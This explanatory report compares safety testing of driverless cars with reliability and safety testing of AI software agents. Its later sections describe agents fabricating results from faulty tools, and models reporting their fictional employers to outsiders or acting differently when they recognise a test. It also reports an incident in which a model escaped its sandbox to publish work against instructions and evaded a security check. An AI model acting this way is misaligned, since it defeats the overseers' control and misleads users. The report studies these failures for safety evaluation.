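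Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. A study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with newer cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent.

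One possible bias is that a driverless car often has nobody inside to be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined crashes involving a significant injury, a tow or an air bag deployment, using data from all US operators. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes, compared with 66% of the human ones. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

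As a rough check, if filling every Waymo car with passengers raised the fleet's injury crashes in the same proportion, from 28 to 44, its rate would still be about 72% below the human rate. Waymo also points out that its air bags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which air bags deploy show a similar reduction.

Jang also found that when a driverless car was in a serious rear-end crash, it was about eight times as likely to be struck from behind as to hit the vehicle ahead. This helps explain why Waymo's smallest significant reduction in injury crashes, 48%, is in rear-end crashes, which made up 88 of its 182 injury crashes. Software changes may prevent fewer of these crashes, although smoother braking could help.

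### A low crash rate and a repeated fault

A fleet can have a low crash rate and still make the same dangerous mistake every week. Suppose that each week its cars drive 4 million miles and break a particular rule ten times, and that one violation in 5,000 injures someone. The fault would cause an injury about once every ten years. At Waymo's overall rate, the fleet would have about 2.7 injury crashes a week from all causes, so nobody could detect the fault in the total.

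A fleet can reduce injuries overall even if a fault makes them more common in a small group. If it prevented 100 injuries to drivers but caused five to children outside schools, total injuries would fall while the children were worse off. Koopman and Widen therefore treat lower overall risk as only one requirement. They also require developers to avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people and to prevent driving that would count as negligent in a human.

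By these criteria, the school bus violations and the flooding recall need correcting even if Waymo's cars injure far fewer people overall.

### Did the cycle make the cars safer?

A low crash rate doesn't show that repairs made Waymo's cars safer, although Waymo credits its "data flywheel" with continuous improvement. The cars have no human driver who could be drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and Waymo designs them to follow the speed limit. They have sensors facing in every direction and can receive advice from remote helpers. They might have been much safer than human drivers from the first day, before any repairs based on operating data.

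Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over Waymo's first 7.14 million driverless miles. Over the 271.3 million miles to June 2026, the rate was 0.67. These rates were 85% and 82% lower, respectively, than those for human drivers. But the early rate rests on about three crashes, so the true rate could plausibly have been between 0.09 and 1.2. Waymo has also entered new cities and changed its method of comparison since then. The data therefore do not show whether safety has improved or declined.

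Detecting the improvement that the growth model predicts would take a great deal of driving. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 24% fall from 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a developer would need about 360 million miles before the change and the same number after it, well over twice Waymo's total.

The developer could get an answer sooner by counting more frequent events, such as near misses. If these were 100 times as common as injury crashes, it would need only about 3.6 million miles in each period, but it would first have to show that fewer near misses mean fewer injuries. Staged releases would provide the strongest evidence if the developer published results and mileage separately for repaired and unrepaired cars. Waymo says it usually combines data from its releases because dividing the miles makes the comparison less precise.

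### Other developers and drones

Public data don't allow a similar assessment of other robotaxi companies. IIHS could not calculate their crash rates because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Jang compared types of crash instead, which doesn't require mileage. This can show that driverless cars have relatively few single-vehicle crashes, but not whether a company's cars crash less often than they used to.

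Companies fill in crash reports differently. Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that a search for "none" alone returned 455 Waymo crashes and only one crash from another company. Towing is also a poor guide to crash severity, because operators may tow a lightly damaged car that can't resume driving by itself.

The drone studies discussed earlier measured failures in simulators and controlled tests. They don't report failures per flight hour for a working fleet across successive software versions, so they can't show whether repeated repairs made a fleet safer.

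## Do these methods work for software agents?

A *software agent* is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. It might query a database or send an email, then read the result and choose its next action. Suppose an airline uses one to handle bookings, and a customer asks to move a flight from Monday to Tuesday. The agent has to find the reservation, check the fare rules, get the customer's consent, change the booking and report the result.

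Testers can make this task harder, just as they can make a motorway cut-in harder, but here the disturbances are mostly text, tool errors and changed goals. The customer might word the request strangely or switch to Wednesday halfway through. The booking system might time out, or the airline's policy might contradict the agent's other instructions.

A software agent's failure is harder to define than a collision. Whether an agent was right to change a booking depends on the policy and on what the customer agreed to, and even testers get this wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys.

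Engineers also have no physical model of which inputs a software agent is likely to receive. They can measure how often drivers leave a gap of 10 metres, but they have no comparable scale for the sentences a customer might write. An airline can count common requests in its records, but it can learn little from them about rare combinations of wording, policy and tool errors. Importance sampling and searches for the most likely failure therefore lack the disturbance model they need. Tests can still find failures and compare agents, but they can seldom show how often an agent will fail in use.

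### Eight successes in a row

An agent may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. If each trial succeeds with probability p, and the trials are independent, the probability of k successes in a row is p^k. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time therefore has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding eight times in a row. To have a 90% chance of doing so, it would need to succeed 98.7% of the time.

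*τ-bench* introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k trials of a task, averaged over tasks. For each task, the estimate from n trials is the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in six of eight trials, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain only successes, so its estimated chance of succeeding twice in a row is 54%.

In Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, 18 models attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each. The tasks included refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims. A program checked the final state of the records, so an agent failed if it changed the wrong record or made an extra change. Three of the results were:

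| Model | Success on one attempt | Success on all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, so a company that counted any success would have rated it highly. Many failed attempts ended normally after valid changes to the records, so a polite closing message or the absence of an error doesn't show that the agent did the job.

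If every task had been equally hard for Claude Opus 5, its chance of 20 successes in a row would have been 0.665^20, or 0.03%. The actual figure was 47.5%, so the model must succeed almost every time on about half the tasks and fail often on the rest. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that an average hides this difference. Two agents can both average 90% when one has a 90% chance on every task and the other always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Over eight trials, the first has a pass^k of 43% and the second 90%. Engineers can find the tenth task and avoid giving it to the second agent, but they can't predict when the first will fail.

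Extra trials also help less than extra tasks when testers want to know how an agent will do on new work. Milletarì and Kundu's formula for the variance of the average success rate is

(variance between tasks + average variance within a task / N) / M,

where M is the number of tasks and N the number of trials of each. Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time on half of all tasks and 35% on the other half. With 25 tasks and eight trials each, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points. Unlimited trials of the same 25 tasks would reduce it only to 6. Spending the original 200 runs on 100 tasks, with two trials each, would reduce it to 4.

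In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), a Gemini model solved 19 of 25 banking tasks at least once in eight attempts, but none of them every time. Claude Opus solved only 17 at least once, but it solved 6 every time. The Gemini model therefore ranks higher only if an occasional success is enough. With so few tasks, the share that Opus solved every time (24%) could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 45% on similar work.

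### Two years of new models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks. They ran each task five times and scored consistency as

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of successes. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

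Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, a combined measure of consistency, robustness and how well the models' stated confidence matched their results. On GAIA, reliability barely improved. The researchers acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with one set-up for each, and that the measures could be combined in other ways. They left safety out of the overall measure because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time can still cause a disaster in the remaining 1%.

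Another model also rephrased each task in five ways without changing its meaning, and some agents' success rates fell noticeably. This stress test is easy to run and has no close equivalent for a car.

### Tools that fail quietly

Fault injection carries over well to software agents, since a tester can alter a tool's response as easily as a sensor's. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server. They injected nine kinds of fault, for 2,100 runs in all. They compared each final answer with the correct one and separated honest failures, in which the agent reported that it had no result, from *fabrications*, in which it asserted something wrong or unsupported.

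The agents gave the right answer in 19% to 68% of runs and fabricated one in 6% to 26%. The kind of fault affected fabrication more than the choice of agent did:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of the data returned | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Corrupted data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
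| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. Partial data, like a frozen camera image, are hard to notice. When the researchers replaced the misleading data at the same point with an explicit refusal, which is as obvious as an empty lidar frame, fabrication fell from 35% to 16%.

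They also added a second, stronger model to watch the agent and a program that checked whether the figures in the answer appeared in the tools' output. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. But when the tools returned partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a total calculated from half the rows is consistent with the rows the agent received. Instructing the agent never to invent values didn't help with partial data either. A tool that reported how many rows it should have returned would address the problem more directly.

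Kaynar and colleagues' results cover only runs with planned faults, so they don't show how many of these tasks the agents would have failed without the faults. In 118 of the runs, the agent never encountered the fault because it never made the affected call. An agent's actions therefore partly determine which disturbances it encounters, whereas a car can't choose whether another vehicle cuts in.

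By contrast, Rabanser and colleagues found that most models did almost as well with tool faults as without them. The two results are compatible, since an agent can be robust to scattered errors and still fail when the one table it needs is incomplete. Rabanser's team injected faults at random with a probability of 20%, while Kaynar's team aimed each fault at a particular call, and six of Kaynar's nine kinds of fault persisted no matter how often the agent retried.

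### What a fault test proves

An agent that passes on false information may have ignored evidence against it or never seen any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flight change that the tester has blocked, even though the tool returns a success message. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has been changed before it looks at the unchanged booking. In another, it looks at the booking first and still tells the customer the same thing.

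Both runs are failures, but they need different repairs. The first agent has to check before it reports, and the second has to act on what it reads. Across 1,191 runs with injected faults, He and colleagues found 44 in which an agent relied on the false information and contradicting evidence appeared at some point. In 17 of these, the evidence appeared before the agent first used the information. In the other 27 it appeared afterwards, so it would be wrong to describe those runs as agents ignoring the evidence.

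Engineers can test a repair to a software agent much as they resimulate a near miss. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a program that records every response an agent receives, then reruns the agent with a fault in one of them. The agent gets the recorded responses as long as it makes the same calls. Once it makes a different call, its calls go to the real tools, so the responses reflect what it does in the rerun. The developer then switches on a repair and reruns the agent with the same fault.

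A replay of logged traffic can't respond in this way, but the developer needs many reruns here too. The best of five agents passed 105 of the tool's 120 scenarios, and the weakest passed 77. In most failures, the agent confidently used wrong data rather than crashing.

### Long tasks and conflicting instructions

Long tasks stress an agent because each step is another chance to make a mistake. If an agent makes an uncorrected mistake in 1% of its steps, it has an 82% chance of completing 20 steps without one but only a 37% chance of completing 100. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, and some steps matter more than others, so testers have to run long tasks rather than extrapolate from short ones. OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models also became worse at retaining their instructions during long runs.

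An agent that forgets an instruction after 500 steps can appear to be disobeying it. A tester can tell the two apart by repeating the instruction shortly before the step where the agent went wrong. If the failure disappears, the agent had probably forgotten the instruction.

Testers can also give an agent conflicting instructions, for example by placing an instruction on a web page to do something the user has forbidden. They must decide beforehand which instruction takes priority, because otherwise they could count either response as a failure.

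### Audits that use other models

Benchmarks with fixed tasks miss behaviour that nobody thought to include, such as deceiving a user or switching off a monitoring tool. In an *automated behavioural audit*, one language model invents situations, the model under test acts in them and a third scores the result. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool for this, released by the company that makes the Claude models. An audit works as follows:

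1. A researcher writes a *seed instruction* in ordinary language. It might describe a financial adviser whose firm is about to impose a policy that harms its clients.
2. The auditor model turns the seed into a detailed situation, with a system prompt, a user and simulated tools.
3. The target model responds. The auditor plays the user, makes up the tools' output and adapts to what the target does. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
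4. The judge model picks out the important passages of the transcript, then uses them to write a summary and score 36 qualities, such as deception of the user, from 1 to 10.
5. The researcher reads the most worrying transcripts and revises the seed.

The auditor plays the same role as the adversary in adaptive stress testing, but its instructions include no measure of how probable a situation is. How plausible the situations are depends on the researcher and on the auditor's training.

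Anthropic applied 111 seeds to 14 models and found examples of deception, resistance to oversight and help with harmful requests. Some models also reported their fictional employers to outsiders for harmless acts, such as releasing clean water into the sea. The researchers suspected that the models were acting out what looked like a story about a scandal. They changed one feature of the situation at a time and found that how much independence the model had and whether senior managers were involved both affected how often the models went to outsiders.

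Petri is meant for finding behaviour. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool for measuring a behaviour that researchers have already identified. The tool uses models to study a description of the behaviour and then write many different scenarios that might provoke it. The target acts in each scenario, and a judge scores the transcripts. The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7 out of 10.

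That share, like a collision rate in adversarial traffic, doesn't measure the rate in ordinary use. It also depends on which model plays the adversary. In one of Bloom's tests, researchers had instructed a model to become steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. When GPT-5 ran the scenarios, the instructed model scored only about 1 point higher on average than the same model without the instruction. When other models ran them, the difference was about 6 points.

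### Does the scorer agree with people?

An audit produces far too many transcripts for people to read, so a judge model scores them, and the results are only as reliable as its scores. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75.

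This is good agreement, but with only 40 transcripts the higher figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. There were about three transcripts for each of the 12 behaviours, so a judge could be poor at assessing one behaviour without much effect on overall agreement. The researchers had refined their instructions by studying the Claude models' mistakes, which probably favoured those models.

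A high correlation also doesn't show that the scores are at the right level. A judge that added two points to every human score would rank the transcripts perfectly but push many of them over the threshold of 7. Gupta and colleagues therefore checked low, medium and high scores separately, and found that Opus 4.1 and people agreed most often on low and high scores.

They also checked the whole process on models with known behaviour. They instructed models to show ten unusual traits and hid the instructions from the judge. Bloom distinguished these models from ordinary ones on nine of the ten traits. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often.

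AI models used as judges can favour models from the same company. In Anthropic's trial of Petri, GPT-5 gave three OpenAI models better scores than other judges did. Anthropic averaged the scores of five judges from three companies to reduce such effects, but it was still testing its own models with its own tool. Meridian Labs develops a later version, *Inspect Petri*, with a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

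Judges agree more often when the question is narrower. Two of Kaynar and colleagues' judges agreed on 94% of runs when they only had to compare the agent's answer with the correct one, but on 67% when they had to sort its behaviour into categories such as drifting from the goal or repeating a failed call. Testers should use a known answer wherever a task has one, and keep the broader judgements for behaviour such as deception, which can't be checked against a known answer.

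### When a model recognises a test

A language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which is called *evaluation awareness*. If it behaves more carefully during the test, it can look safer than it is. A car's software doesn't drive more carefully because it is in a simulator, although it may respond badly to unrealistic simulated images.

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time in a certain kind of situation, but never when it recognises that the situation is a test. If it recognises 60% of the tests, testers will see it misbehave in only 4% of them. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't correct this underestimate.

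Artificial situations contain many clues that they aren't real. Some of Petri's messages carried dates from before the target model's training ended, so they couldn't have come from live use. The auditor was also recognisable when it imitated human users, because it used the word "genuine" 183 times as often as real people did.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two ways to reduce evaluation awareness. Researchers rewrote the seeds with more concrete detail, which left the auditor less to make up. They also added a model that checks each of the auditor's messages and returns any that seem unrealistic for rewriting. On Claude models, the new seeds reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7%, the checker by 37.2% and the two together by 47.3%.

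In the example above, a reduction of 47.3% would lower the share of recognised tests from 60% to about 32%. Testers would then see misbehaviour in 6.8% of all tests, which is closer to the true rate but still too low. The researchers counted only cases in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a test. A model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and Anthropic has no firm evidence yet of how much the remedies help in such cases.

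The remedies made the tests more realistic, but they also placed the tempting opportunities later and among more routine material. Several models took fewer unrequested actions in these tests. After reading the transcripts, the researchers thought it more likely that some models had missed the opportunities than that they had become safer. A tester therefore has to check that the model encountered the opportunity before counting restraint as a pass.

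Tests built from real usage should contain fewer such clues, because the files, requests and tool responses come from actual work. Testers can take a recorded session, remove private information and let a new model continue from the moment before something went wrong. As with a traffic log, testers have to simulate what happens after the model departs from the recording. OpenAI built tests from incidents in its own use and reports that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in service. It doesn't report how often the model recognised them as tests.

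### An incident, a pause and a new release

OpenAI's post, published on 20 July 2026, describes how one agent failed, was repaired and returned to use. The company had given some employees access to a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI's existing tests had not predicted the failures.

In one internal evaluation, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI told it to post the results only to the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the public benchmark's instructions, which were to submit results to a public code repository. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to keep it off the outside network, and submitted its work publicly. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them.

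In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked it, it found a way around the check and openly stated that this was its purpose. OpenAI concludes that approving actions one at a time isn't enough, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve.

OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

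- It turned the incidents into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember instructions over long runs.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it until the user has looked.
- It made the model's actions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reports no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

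OpenAI notes that the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the replay, so a run with no alerts may not have tested the monitor. The severity ratings are also debatable. One of the commands the monitor missed would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, and it did no harm only because it timed out. Engineers who study near misses on the road would rank it by the harm it could have caused.

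Outsiders can verify very little of this. The submission is in the public repository, and several later record-setting entries cite it. It confirms that the model's work got there, but not which instructions the model had or how it left the sandbox. OpenAI doesn't report how many sessions it monitored, how many incidents it found, how many situations it replayed or how often the monitor raised false alarms. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a failure rate before and after the changes, and the weeks without a reported incident are weak evidence that the changes worked. Those weeks also cover only a small group of employees who knew they were using an experimental system.

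### Containing the test itself

The public submission happened during a test. On 30 July 2026, ten days after OpenAI's post, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured tests of its own models had reached real organisations. A simulated car can't hit anyone outside the simulator, but a software agent's test environment runs on ordinary computers, and a wrong setting can connect it to the networks everyone else uses.

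A stress test of an agent therefore needs its own containment, especially since the test rewards the agent for getting past obstacles. Testers can keep real accounts and passwords out of the environment, replace outside services with imitations and block every connection the task doesn't need. They should confirm that the isolation works before the agent starts, watch the agent from outside and be able to stop the run at once. They also need to know whom to warn if something gets out.

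Containment also has a resilience limit, which depends on the agent. OpenAI's sandbox held when its models stopped after a few attempts, but it failed when one kept trying for an hour. Containing earlier models is therefore weak evidence that a sandbox will contain a more persistent one.
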